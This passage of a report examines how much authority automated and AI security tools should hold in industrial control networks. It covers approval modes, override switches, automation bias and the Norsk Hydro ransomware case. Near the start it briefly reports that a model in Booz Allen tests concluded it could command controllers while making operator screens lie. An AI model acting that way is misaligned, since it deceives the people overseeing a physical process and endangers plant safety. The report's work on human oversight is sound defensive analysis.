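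Isolating the PLC after the intruder's first command can also leave that command in effect. Suppose the intruder lowers the furnace's set point at minute 17. The temperature then falls by 2 degrees a minute, and the steel tolerates a drop of 20 degrees, so the batch is spoiled at minute 27 unless someone restores the set point. If the tool isolates the PLC at once, it blocks further commands, but the PLC keeps the intruder's set point and the operator cannot correct it from her screen. If a person instead takes until minute 18 to cut off the workstation, and the operator restores the set point at minute 20, the temperature has dropped by only 6 degrees and the batch is saved.

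This works only if the operator knows the true temperature. In the Booz Allen tests, a model concluded that it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review cautions that the model inferred this ability, which does not prove that anyone had deceived a real operator. A separately wired thermometer would help here too.

Automatic action is much easier to justify where an attack could injure people within seconds and stopping the process is known to be safe. Wherever possible, a safety system triggered by physical measurements should handle this danger, because it does not have to recognise an attack. If no measurement gives enough warning, a plant may reasonably let a security tool stop the process without asking a person. The decision is harder when stopping is also dangerous, as with an electromagnet that is carrying steel over people. Nobody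 can weigh the two dangers in a few seconds, so engineers have to compare them before the plant runs. They may conclude that the plant needs changes, such as a backup power supply for the magnet or a rule that keeps people out from under it.

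## How much authority a tool can hold

A plant that compares dangers in advance must also decide what a security tool may do about them on its own. A tool's capability is the range of tasks it can perform, such as recognising an attack or writing a firewall rule. Its authority is what it can do without a new human decision, including actions the plant approved in advance. If the tool in the invented plant has the firewall password and its settings let it cut off the furnace zone, it has the authority to do so, even if the plant's written procedure requires it to ask first.

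A tool's greater capability does not by itself justify giving it more authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 systems that use language models to help run cloud services. It classifies each system by what it had done in tests rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen only advised people, six could gather their own evidence but change nothing, and two could change the running service within tight restrictions. One of those two was supported by a user study and the other by testbeds. Neither had gone through a controlled comparison in real operation that measured harmful side effects as well as recovery.

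Granting a tool authority is also easier in a cloud service than in a factory. Software that restarts one part of a cloud service relies on that part being replaceable, as Zhao and colleagues note; the invented plant has only one furnace PLC.

### Five degrees of authority

| Degree | What the tool does without a new human decision | What happens if nobody answers | Level on the ten-level scale |
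|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Collects data and raises alarms | Nothing changes | 1 |
| Recommend | Also proposes one or more responses | Nothing changes | 2 to 4 |
| Act after approval | Also prepares a response, ready to run | Nothing changes | 5 |
| Act unless vetoed | Carries out the response after a stated delay | The response goes ahead | 6 |
| Act then report | Carries out the response at once and informs people | The response has already taken effect | 7 |

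At night, one supervisor may be looking after the whole plant, and a request can easily go unanswered for twenty minutes. If the tool needs approval, a real intruder keeps working during that time, whereas if it can act unless someone vetoes it, a mistaken response goes ahead. Managers choosing between these two degrees of authority are deciding which error they would rather risk when nobody answers.

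The supervisor also needs enough time to veto an action. In the earlier timeline, the plant had less than nine minutes after the alarm to start its response, so the tool's delay before acting has to be shorter than that. If the supervisor needs four minutes to reach a screen and read the alarm, a five-minute delay gives her a chance to object. If she needs ten, the tool has to act before she can object, so "act unless vetoed" becomes "act then report" in practice.

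The ten-level scale comes from research on automation in general. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A tool that only observes may be fully automatic in the first two stages while people choose and carry out every response, so its level 1 in the table applies only to the last two stages.

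At level 8 of the scale, the computer reports what it has done only when asked. At level 9 it reports only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores people altogether. A plant has no good reason to go beyond level 7, because operators can't see the true state of their process if they don't know that a tool has cut a connection.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They also point out that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. If the tool ends vendor sessions by itself, the supervisor no longer has to approve each disconnection, but someone has to notice which sessions it ended by mistake.

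Critics object that the scale treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control. Automatically ending the vendor's session at minute 7 increased human control over the furnace decision, because it gave a person more time to make it. The four stages also leave out how to reverse an action, which a factory has to plan separately.

People often describe these arrangements as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". "In the loop" usually means that the tool cannot act until a person approves. "On the loop" means that the tool acts while a person supervises and can intervene, which covers both "act unless vetoed" and "act then report". But usage varies. Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT* applies "in the loop" to systems that only advise, while the survey in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, from the security vendor Darktrace, applies it to systems that act after approval.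 Buyers can avoid the confusion by asking what the tool does when nobody responds.

### Degrees for four actions

A single tool can hold different degrees of authority for different actions. The right degree also depends on the equipment affected and on what the plant is producing at the time. For the invented plant, these would be reasonable choices:

| Action | Degree during production | Main reason | When the degree changes |
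|---|---|---|---|
| End a vendor's session | Act then report | A mistake costs 200 euros, and waiting may let an intruder in | Approval needed during a repair the plant has booked |
| Isolate the engineering workstation | Act unless vetoed within five minutes | Production rarely needs it, but an engineer may be using it for an urgent repair | Approval needed while a program is loading onto a PLC |
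| Isolate the HMI server | Act after approval | Operators lose their view of all three cells | Act then report when all three cells are shut down |
| Isolate the furnace PLC | Recommend | A mistake can cost 60,000 euros, and someone should be at the furnace first | Act then report when the furnace is cold and empty |

It would be sensible for the tool to start the five-minute countdown for the workstation only if suspicious activity there continues after the tool has ended the vendor's session. The tool should not start it after every alarm, because the invented plant has about ten false alarms a day. If nobody objects, the tool isolates the workstation at about minute 12, four minutes before the intruder would enter the control network.

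For the furnace PLC, "recommend" is safer than "act after approval", even though a person decides in both cases. When the tool acts after approval, the connection closes a second after the supervisor presses a button in the control room. If the tool can only recommend, staff must isolate the PLC themselves, so they can first send someone to the furnace to read the temperature and stay there. This takes longer, which is a disadvantage if an intruder is already sending commands. The plant could reduce the delay by keeping a trained person near the furnace during every batch.

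The changes in the last column depend on the tool receiving the correct state of production. An intruder who can make the furnace appear cold and empty could raise the tool's authority from "recommend" to "act then report" and then trigger an alarm. The plant should check the furnace's reported state against a source the intruder can't easily alter, such as the separately wired thermometer, and keep the lower degree of authority whenever the two disagree.

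### What two vendors' products permit

Nozomi Arc is Nozomi Networks' security software for Windows, Mac and Linux computers in industrial networks, such as HMI servers and engineering workstations. The company's *Nozomi Arc Adds Flexible Automated Threat Prevention for OT Endpoints* describes three modes. Detection mode raises alarms without intervening. Quarantine mode stops a malicious file from running and keeps it so that staff can analyse, restore or delete it. Delete mode removes the file immediately.

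On the scale above, detection mode is "observe", and the other two modes are "act then report". As Nozomi Networks describes them, none of the three requires a person's approval before the tool acts. The company says delete mode shortens response times, but quarantine already stops the file from running, so the extra benefit seems small. The extra risk is larger, because staff can't simply restore a deleted file that turns out to belong to the HMI software.

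The prevention engine looks for known signs of malware and applies behavioural rules, so it might not use machine learning. Either way, a plant has to decide how much authority to give it. Another Nozomi product, an assistant built on a language model, uses more advanced AI but has less authority than the engine. It summarises incidents and recommends next steps, according to Techzine's *Nozomi introduces AI assistant for OT and IoT security*.

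Mitchell (2025), in *Nozomi unveils automated cyber defence for industrial networks*, reports Nozomi's claim that Arc was the first product able to automate threat responses in OT. Its rival Darktrace had already described such a product in January 2024. Darktrace's *RESPOND/OT Product Brief* lists actions ranging from severing a connection to isolating a device. The product carries out these actions itself or through the plant's firewalls.

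Darktrace lets customers set this product to act alone or in "human confirmation mode", which matches "act after approval". Cox-Robinson (2024), in *Three Ways AI Secures OT & ICS from Cyber Attacks*, writes that customers can choose the mode separately for each device, type of device or part of the network. The invented plant could therefore let the product act alone at the vendor gateway and require confirmation for the furnace PLC.

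Those options depend on the equipment affected, not on the state of production. In *Self-Healing by design*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026) write that they know of no openly available autonomous system that adjusts to the current operating state of what it protects. A plant that wants the tool's authority to change when a batch starts may have to build its own link between the tool and the production state, or have staff change the setting.

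Cox-Robinson also says that the product blocks only anomalous or risky behaviour and otherwise lets equipment operate normally. This is clearly better than isolating a whole device, but it doesn't guarantee that production will continue. If the furnace starts a rarely used recipe, the product may cut the connection that carries the recipe because it is anomalous.

### The case for automatic action and the case for passive monitoring

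Darktrace argues for automatic action by citing incidents in which its product had to wait for a person. *To be XOR not to be* describes a customer that had chosen human confirmation mode. XorDDoS, malware that makes computers flood other networks with traffic, arrived in the early hours, when nobody was likely to be around to confirm a response, and the infection succeeded. Darktrace says its product would have prevented the infection entirely if it had been allowed to act alone.

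The company's other example comes from a public administration's office network. *Stopping Trickbot* (Jarvis, 2022) describes how malware spread to about 280 devices while the product was in confirmation mode. Darktrace warned the customer when 160 of those devices began contacting the attackers' servers. The attackers then lay low for more than a month before downloading what was probably ransomware. At that point the security team switched the product to autonomous mode, and it blocked the attackers within seconds.

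Both accounts come from the seller, who also judges what would have happened otherwise. The XorDDoS case supports automatic action at night, at least where a mistake would do little harm. The Trickbot case is weaker evidence against requiring approval, because an approval step of a few minutes can't explain why the infection survived for more than a month after a warning. A plant with the same problem might gain as much from a rule that someone must deal with every serious warning by the end of the shift.

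Finner and colleagues make a more general case, drawing on ships and cloud software. They compare a security operations centre to slow, deliberate thinking, since its staff may have to make hundreds of decisions during one incident. They liken automatic defences in individual components to reflexes. Their design principles call for systems to be "as autonomous as possible", but also for proportional responses and for the system's owner to set the limits that trigger them. A factory could follow all of these principles and still find that very little autonomy is possible around a furnace.

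Supporters of passive monitoring want tools in production networks only to observe. *Industrial Immune System*, an older Darktrace data sheet, explains that the product receives only copies of network traffic because, in many industrial applications, "even the slightest interruption in service can be damaging". Darktrace's later products can interrupt traffic, but the processes they protect are no more tolerant of interruptions than before.

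Computertrends' *IT a OT pod jednou střechou*, a Czech article about a vendor's monitoring product, describes two companies where the product alerts people, who then look for the cause. EG.D, a Czech operator of critical infrastructure, installed about 90 probes and soon found several wrongly configured devices. Volkswagen Slovakia uses the product to find and investigate unusual communication in a plant with hundreds of automated machines. If a tool had automatically isolated EG.D's wrongly configured devices, it might have interrupted equipment that had been running acceptably for years.

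Passive monitoring also needs strong fixed defences, because monitoring alone won't stop an intruder while staff investigate. Preçi, the security chief at Lindal Group, told Help Net Security that controlling the pathways through an industrial network often matters more than controlling individual devices. If a firewall already keeps the vendor gateway from reaching the furnace zone, staff have more time to respond.

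### How much authority tools have today

In Finland, people still make nearly all the decisions. ETN, a Finnish trade publication, reports on a 2026 market survey of industrial networks by Advania, an IT services company. AI can help monitor the networks, identify problems and plan changes, but companies want people to decide. Timo Lindfors, who runs Advania's networking business, says customers first want to know what the AI proposes, why, and what the risks are. They then make the change themselves ("recommend") or let the AI carry it out ("act after approval").

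Lindfors knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes how the network operates without human approval, though he may not know of every site. He is discussing network changes in general, but his conditions for granting AI more authority also apply to containment, which is one kind of change. The AI should present a plan for undoing each change before making it, and it should begin with tasks whose possible problems the plant can manage. He says, "As things work, the limits are loosened."

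Other surveys also find that far more companies are interested in AI tools than give them authority to act. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) presents a survey by Takepoint Research, which Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored.

| Finding among Takepoint's respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Using, testing, evaluating or planning AI for OT security | 87.7% |
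| Using AI for threat detection and alerting | 33.8% |
| Using AI for incident response and triage | 22.2% |
| Using AI for several OT security functions | 7.9% |
| Using AI agents for OT security in production | 5.0% |
| Have formally mapped which AI decisions could affect processes, safety systems or continuity | 11.9% |

The 87.7 percent includes companies that have only made plans, so it should not be compared with the 10 percent of respondents who were using AI for industrial security in an earlier survey by SANS (2024). Even the 5 percent who run agents may use them only to investigate, not to contain anything. The 11.9 percent is more worrying, because a plant can't sensibly assign degrees of authority to AI decisions until it has mapped which of them can affect its process.

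Darktrace asked more directly about authority, but it surveyed security professionals in general, not only those in industry. Fourteen percent said that AI in their security operations centre could act independently, 70 percent said it could act with human approval, and 13 percent said it only made recommendations. Among chief information security officers, 18 percent said that AI could act independently and 5 percent that it only made recommendations, compared with 9 and 27 percent of threat analysts.

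Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how much their organisations have automated. The executives may work for different kinds of companies than the group they were compared with, but the gap between the two groups gives a plant good reason to check its tool's settings instead of asking a manager what the tool is allowed to do.

### Who makes the decision

Even if a tool needs a person's approval to act, the plant still has to decide whose. No single person in the invented plant knows all three figures in the cost rule: the probability of an attack (*p*), the loss that containment would avert (*L*) and the cost of containment (*C*).

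| Person | Knows best | Often does not know | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Whether the alarm resembles an attack (*p*) | What each machine is doing tonight | Decides about remote sessions and vendor accounts |
| Shift supervisor | What is in the furnace and who is in the robot cell (*C* tonight) | Whether a strange login is hostile | Approves or vetoes actions that affect a running cell |
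| Process engineer | What an attacker could damage (*L*) and what each PLC does when a connection breaks | What has changed since the last day shift | Sets the degrees and conditions in advance |
| Outside service provider | How similar attacks developed at other customers | The plant's equipment and current production | Recommends, and carries out pre-approved actions |

An analyst can't always make up for missing plant knowledge by looking at the network. Only 14 percent of respondents to a 2026 survey by the security vendor Fortinet had full visibility of their OT systems, up from 5 percent a year earlier, SecurityBrief UK reports. An analyst who can't see that the robot PLC sends the furnace its "rack empty" signal may think the connection between them is safe to cut.

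The shift supervisor is usually the best person to approve actions against running equipment, because she is on site all night and can check the machines. But she needs the analyst's assessment in terms she can use. If the analyst writes "someone may be able to change your furnace settings" instead of "possible credential misuse on the HMI server", she will know what to look for. Even then, she may not be able to judge the request in the time available.

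An outside provider may have the only staff who are awake and trained to recognise the attack. That is a good reason to let the provider end vendor sessions, but not to let it isolate the furnace, because it can't see the batch and usually has nobody on site to watch the temperature.

Many plants have not settled these roles. Dean Parsons, who ran incident exercises and security assessments at industrial sites in 2025, reports in an article for SANS (2025) that delays often came from uncertainty about who leads containment, who may decide to keep operating through an attack and who has authority to isolate control systems. He found that organisations recovered fastest when their leaders had defined how to make these decisions. The more mature organisations now practise their response plans every quarter instead of once a year.

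Suppose the invented plant has not decided who can approve the tool's actions, and at 03:00 the tool asks for permission to isolate the HMI server because of ransomware. The analyst thinks only production staff may disconnect production equipment. The supervisor thinks it is a computer problem and waits for the analyst. The process engineer is asleep. While the analyst and the supervisor wait for someone else to act, the ransomware reaches the engineering workstation.

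The opposite can happen too. The supervisor decides to bring the furnace to a controlled stop and needs her screens to do it. The analyst, who doesn't know this, approves the isolation, and her screens go blank halfway through. Both have acted reasonably on what they know, but the furnace is now only partly shut down and nobody in the control room can monitor it. If the plant had made the supervisor responsible for approving the isolation, she could have finished the stop first or sent someone to the furnace.

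*The new battleground for ICS/OT*, from the IT governance association ISACA, advises leaders to identify who owns the risk decisions and under what conditions AI may act autonomously. The plant also has to decide who may change those conditions. In the Trickbot case, the security team switched the product from confirmation mode to autonomous mode mid-attack. If an analyst did the same for the whole invented plant, the tool could isolate the furnace without anyone's confirmation, even though the analyst has no authority to isolate it.

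The plant can prevent this by letting an analyst increase the tool's authority only over actions the analyst could take alone. For the furnace and the HMI server, an increase could require agreement from both the security team and the shift supervisor. Lindfors says many critical sites already have a second expert check network changes people propose. Anyone on duty should be able to reduce the tool's authority at once, but they should tell the security team, because an intruder would also want the tool switched to "observe".

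## When human approval and override are real

Making the shift supervisor responsible for approving an isolation doesn't guarantee that she decides anything. If she has thirty seconds, doesn't understand the warning and expects blame for refusing, she will probably approve whatever the tool recommends. The log will record human approval, although the outcome would have been the same with nobody there. A person has real authority over a security action only if she has:

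- adequate information about the threat and the process;
- enough time to consider it;
- the competence to judge it;
- the freedom to refuse;
- a working means to stop or reverse the action.

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. For example, an expert with ten seconds to decide and a beginner with an hour are both guessing.

### Approval buttons without authority

Suppose the tool in the invented plant reports an unauthorised program download to the furnace PLC and recommends isolating it. The vendor had phoned the day shift about a faulty heater and agreed to repair it overnight, but nobody entered the job in the maintenance system or told the supervisor about the call. She approves the isolation, which is the right decision given the information she has.

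Summaries by language models can create similar gaps. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which a model working alone often left critical details out of its summaries or introduced errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries took them less effort and were easier to read.

A supervisor can have complete information but too little time to read it. If an intruder will enter the control network in one minute and the evidence takes four minutes to read, the supervisor can't make an informed decision, even though the approval button works until the last second.

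The person approving an action has to be competent on the particular equipment. A relief supervisor from another site may know furnaces well but not know that this one opens its door only after a network signal from the robot PLC. She could study a full list of the connections the tool would cut for an hour without realising that the batch would be stuck inside.

Small details of procedure can take away the freedom to refuse, for example when approving takes one click but refusing requires a written justification to the head of security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when the correction took extra effort. Annotation is very different from plant security, but making refusal as easy as approval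 takes so little effort that a plant needn't wait for better evidence.

The last condition fails if the "undo" button is on a web page that the supervisor opens through the HMI server. Once the tool has isolated that server, she can't reach the button.

### Automation bias and time pressure

Even when all five conditions seem to hold, people may rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as approving an unnecessary isolation of the furnace.

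In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a process-control simulation with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the system miss faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses later made fewer errors of omission but were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. A plant that trains supervisors only on missed alarms may therefore do little to prevent mistaken approvals.

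Job experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
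|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In two experiments on time pressure in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, an automated aid reduced the harm that haste did to decisions only if participants made their own assessment before seeing its advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found in an online experiment that people who saw the AI's advice first were quicker but over-relied on it more often than people who saw it afterwards, whether or not they were under time pressure.

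In the 25 interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, security operations centre staff gave over-reliance on AI the highest risk rating of the five risks presented to them. One manager said staff come to trust a language model until "they skip the review, because it's easier". A few participants admitted that they didn't always check its output. They also thought that people feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. These are perceptions, so they help explain why reviews fail but don't measure how often reviews fail.

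Automated aids still have benefits. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three aids for a supervisory control task. Participants with an aid did better on both the main task and a secondary one than participants working manually.

The time-pressure experiments also found that a person working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. That is a good reason to remove the person where the aid is highly reliable and the person knows nothing that the aid doesn't. But a shift supervisor may know about a phone call, a worker inside the robot cell or an unusual grade of steel. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, partly because analysts contribute this kind of context.

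### How far the experiments apply to a factory

Many experiments on automation bias probably exaggerate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker in studies where experts performed tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way. Supervisors and analysts are experts with a stake in the result, so they may be less prone to the bias than the online workers.

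The radiologists were experts too, yet wrong suggestions misled them badly. According to the review, their figures don't transfer directly even to medical practice, because the AI product was simulated. The radiologists also saw ten correct suggestions in a row at the start, whereas a supervisor who receives every alarm in the invented plant would see almost nothing but false ones. She is therefore more likely to ignore the tool than to trust it. If the plant filters the alarms so that most requests are sound, over-reliance becomes the greater danger.

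The plant can estimate how good an approver has to be. Suppose a request to isolate the furnace PLC has a 5 percent chance of concerning a real attack, and asking the supervisor takes 12 minutes. As before, a mistaken isolation costs 60,000 euros, and the delay costs an average of 200,000 euros in a real attack. If she refuses a share *k* of the mistaken requests and approves all the real ones, asking her is better than isolating at once when

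0.95 × *k* × 60,000 > 0.05 × 200,000

This requires *k*, the share of mistaken requests the approver catches, to be above about 18 percent. If she also refused one in ten real requests, and so lost the 2 million euros that isolation would have saved, the average cost would rise by 10,000 euros per request and she would need to catch about 35 percent of the mistakes. An approver who catches no mistakes only adds delay. A plant can measure *k* by including mistaken requests in drills.

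### Alarm fatigue

The invented plant's tool raises about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm about every hundred days. A supervisor who received them all and refused every request to act would be right 99.9 percent of the time, and she would make no errors until the first real attack.

People who get many alarms that need no action gradually stop paying attention to them, which is called alarm fatigue. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* cites earlier studies in which false positives contributed to analysts' burnout, and time spent checking them made analysts more likely to miss real threats. It also cites a contrary study, whose participants considered false positives less of a problem than managers' focus on metrics, which more accurate software wouldn't fix.

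Most of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* nevertheless wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense when an analyst can discard a mistaken alert in a minute, but less so when each alert becomes a request to someone who is also running a furnace. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. All three conditions may apply to a night supervisor at 05:00.

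*Managing the unexpected*, a control-room experiment by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), indicates which kinds of support help operators. The researchers recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and gave each of four groups different support. One group had no alarm prioritisation, and another had the same system with prioritised alarms.

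In the hardest scenario, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating. The group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors (*p* = 0.034), meaning that fewer of them let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Error rates didn't differ significantly in the two easier scenarios, which had no flood. During the flood, however, the group without prioritised alarms chose settings closer to those in the written procedure.

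A plant can apply this by keeping most alarms away from the supervisor. If the invented plant had two truly independent detectors and sent her only the cases that both flagged, she would receive about seven requests a year, nearly half of them real, and could take each one seriously. But seven requests spread over several supervisors would give each very little practice, so the plant would need drills.

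### What an approval request should show

Suppose the vendor's account has loaded a program onto the furnace PLC. The tool has ended the session, but the engineering workstation then connects to the PLC again. The tool may only recommend isolating the PLC, so staff would have to do it by hand. At 03:00, this request reaches the shift supervisor:

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The vendor account logged in at 02:40 and loaded a new program onto the furnace PLC by 02:55. No maintenance job exists. At 02:58, after the session had ended, the engineering workstation connected to the PLC again. |
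| Still unknown | Whether the vendor was making a real repair. Nobody has reached the vendor by phone. |
| Exact action | Send a trained person to the furnace, then unplug the network cable from the furnace PLC. |
| Affected equipment | The furnace PLC, its screens in the control room and the robot's "rack empty" signal. |
| Production state | The batch is halfway through its four-hour cycle. The screen and the separately wired thermometer both read 850 degrees. |
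| Expected physical effect | The PLC keeps running the new program. The control room can't see or command the furnace. The door stays shut at 05:00, and the batch is spoiled at 05:30, a loss of 60,000 euros. |
| Consequence of waiting | An intruder could send more commands. A wrong set point could spoil the batch in ten minutes. The over-temperature cut-out works either way. |
| How to undo it | Plug the cable back in and check that the furnace reappears on the screen, which takes about a minute. This doesn't remove the new program. |
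| Milder option | Isolate only the engineering workstation. The furnace keeps its screens and door signal. |
| If nobody answers | The tool isolates the workstation at 03:05 and calls the process engineer. The PLC stays connected. |

A supervisor who reads this request would have good reason to refuse it. She could instead let the tool isolate the workstation, send someone to the furnace and have the analyst keep calling the vendor. If the two temperature readings then began to differ, she would have a much stronger reason to unplug the cable. She would probably have approved a request that showed only the evidence and a red button.

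The approval request is long for someone in a hurry. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites research in which analysts under pressure needed concise explanations they could act on, and generic explanations of an AI's reasoning often didn't help. It also cites an explainable-AI tool that analysts rarely used and that didn't improve their accuracy. In the invented plant, the request could show the action, the physical effect and the deadline in large type, with the rest below.

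Process engineers should write the lines about physical effects and reversal in advance, and the production state should come directly from plant instruments. A language model could summarise the evidence, with links to the original records, but its explanation can increase people's trust in a mistake. Some of the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* warned that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer and that its source citations aren't always reliable.

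The time-pressure experiments suggest showing the supervisor the evidence and production state first, then asking what she thinks is happening before she sees the recommendation. This is worth the extra minute when she has twelve minutes to decide. If she has only two, the plant should rely on a pre-approved action.

### When nobody answers

Waiting for approval can let ransomware spread, but acting without it can blank the operators' screens in the middle of a controlled shutdown. The plant should therefore decide, for each action and production state, whether the tool waits or acts by default.

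The furnace request uses a mild action to gain time and passes the decision to someone else. If the supervisor and the process engineer each miss one night request in five, independently of each other, both will miss only one in 25. But if both receive requests through the same phone system and it fails, having a second person doesn't help.

Silence may also mean that the request never arrived. An intruder who controls the plant's mail server could delete it, and the tool might have cut the connection that carries it. The plant should therefore send urgent requests by a route outside the plant network, such as a pager or a separate mobile connection, and require someone to confirm receipt. If no one confirms, staff at the security operations centre can phone the control room.

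### Overriding a tool in practice

An override is a person's power to refuse, stop or reverse what a tool does. Refusing is easy if the tool has to wait for the person's answer, but stopping or reversing an action requires equipment that still works after the tool has acted.

The first piece of equipment is a local control switch, which could be a selector beside the furnace with two positions, "remote" and "local". In the local position, the PLC would take set points only from a panel wired directly to it, not from the network. An operator could then hold the furnace at 850 degrees whatever the tool had done to the firewall. This helps only if the PLC's program is sound, because the panel sends its commands through the same PLC. If an attacker has altered the program, the operator still has the emergency stop, which works without the PLC.

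The plant also needs a way to disable the tool that doesn't depend on the network the tool can cut. A key switch in the control room could disconnect the cable through which the tool changes firewall rules. This would limit the tool to "observe", since it would still receive its copy of the network traffic. To prevent misuse, the switch should be in a locked cabinet, and turning the key should sound an alarm at the security operations centre.

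Disabling the tool doesn't undo what it has already done. If the tool has written a rule that blocks the HMI server, the firewall will keep enforcing the rule after the tool is off. Staff therefore need a second step, such as plugging a laptop into the firewall and loading a saved set of rules known to work. The person on night shift has to know where the laptop is and have a password that works without the company's login server. The plant should test the whole sequence with the network disconnected, because a test on a working network won't reveal which steps depend on it.

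Staff fall back on manual operation when they can't restore the network or can't yet trust it. In the invented plant, a worker at the furnace panel would need a printed recipe, a way to record temperatures, and someone to check that the cooling rack is empty before she opens the door. The second person replaces the interlock signal from the robot PLC. People tire and make mistakes that an interlock would prevent, so manual operation is usually slower.

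### Norsk Hydro, 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to run much of its business this way after ransomware struck on 19 March 2019. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) reports that the attack locked files on thousands of computers and affected all 35,000 employees. Briggs wrote the article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. IT staff shut down the network and servers to stop the ransomware from spreading. Many of the systems they shut down were not known to be infected, according to BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*. People decided on the shutdown, as they did at Jaguar Land Rover and Colonial Pipeline.

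Executives couldn't trust the network to carry a warning, so they wrote signs by hand, photographed them and sent the pictures to plant managers by phone. Local shops printed them for the entrances. Employees worked with pen and paper, and at one Norwegian plant two managers searched paper documents to complete customers' orders. Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. Halvor Molland, who ran media relations, told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to the company's heavy machinery could cause severe accidents.

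The results differed greatly between parts of the company, as Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* shows:

| Business area | Production nine days after the attack |
|---|---|
| Energy | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal |
| Primary metal | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extrusion (three units) | 80 to 85 percent |
| Building systems | 40 to 50 percent |

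Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019) reports that the extrusion business, which shapes aluminium to customers' orders, was running at about half capacity two days after the attack and using stock to keep up deliveries. Hydro told Argus that some plants were hard to restart because it couldn't connect to them. The building systems unit was still almost at a standstill after a week, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). BTW Media attributes the extrusion business's larger loss to its greater dependence on production systems and the flow of customer orders, and notes that simpler orders were easier to produce by hand than sophisticated ones.

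Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner, mostly from lost margins and volumes in extrusion. Hydro's *Annual report 2019* (2020) estimated the total at 650 to 750 million kroner, and the company's later web page on the attack gives about 800 million. Briggs put it at nearly 71 million dollars. Insurance covered much of the cost. BTW Media counts payments of 216 million kroner recognised in 2019 and 496 million in 2020.

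These sums cover the whole attack, so they don't show what manual running alone cost. Manual running probably saved far more money than it cost, because four of the five business areas kept producing. But it relied on extra work by thousands of people, and BTW Media points out that a company can't sustain this for long without fatigue and errors. In April, production was near normal in most areas, but invoicing and financial reporting were still delayed. A plant that plans to run by hand should therefore work out how many hours its staff can keep going and decide which products it will make.

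### Keeping manual skills

Hydro was lucky that some retired employees remembered the paper system. Colonial Pipeline had fewer such people to call on. If software runs the furnace every night, the operators who once ran it by hand will eventually leave, and their successors may never have done it.

The same could happen to the skill of judging alarms. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* expected colleagues to lose skills as they grew used to language models, and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) cites Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disengaged mid-flight, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. The aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The analyst's prediction and the crash are good reasons for a plant to find out how quickly its furnace operators lose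 skill, though neither can show this.

Operators can practice manual control without using much of the furnace's capacity. If the invented plant has ten furnace operators and each runs one batch by hand every quarter, they would run 40 practice batches a year, less than 2 percent of the roughly 2,190 the furnace can process. An experienced colleague could stand by, and the operators could use cheaper steel. They would also find out whether the panel works and whether the printed recipes are up to date.

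Drills for approvers should include convincing requests that are wrong, because the participants in Bahner and colleagues' experiment didn't learn to reject wrong diagnoses by experiencing missed alarms. Some requests should be correct, or supervisors will learn to refuse every one. Production staff should help to design the exercises. SANS reports that organisations which include engineers, operators and field technicians in exercises are almost twice as likely to show real engineering readiness. Better-prepared organisations may be more likely to invite them, however, so the exercises may not explain the whole difference.

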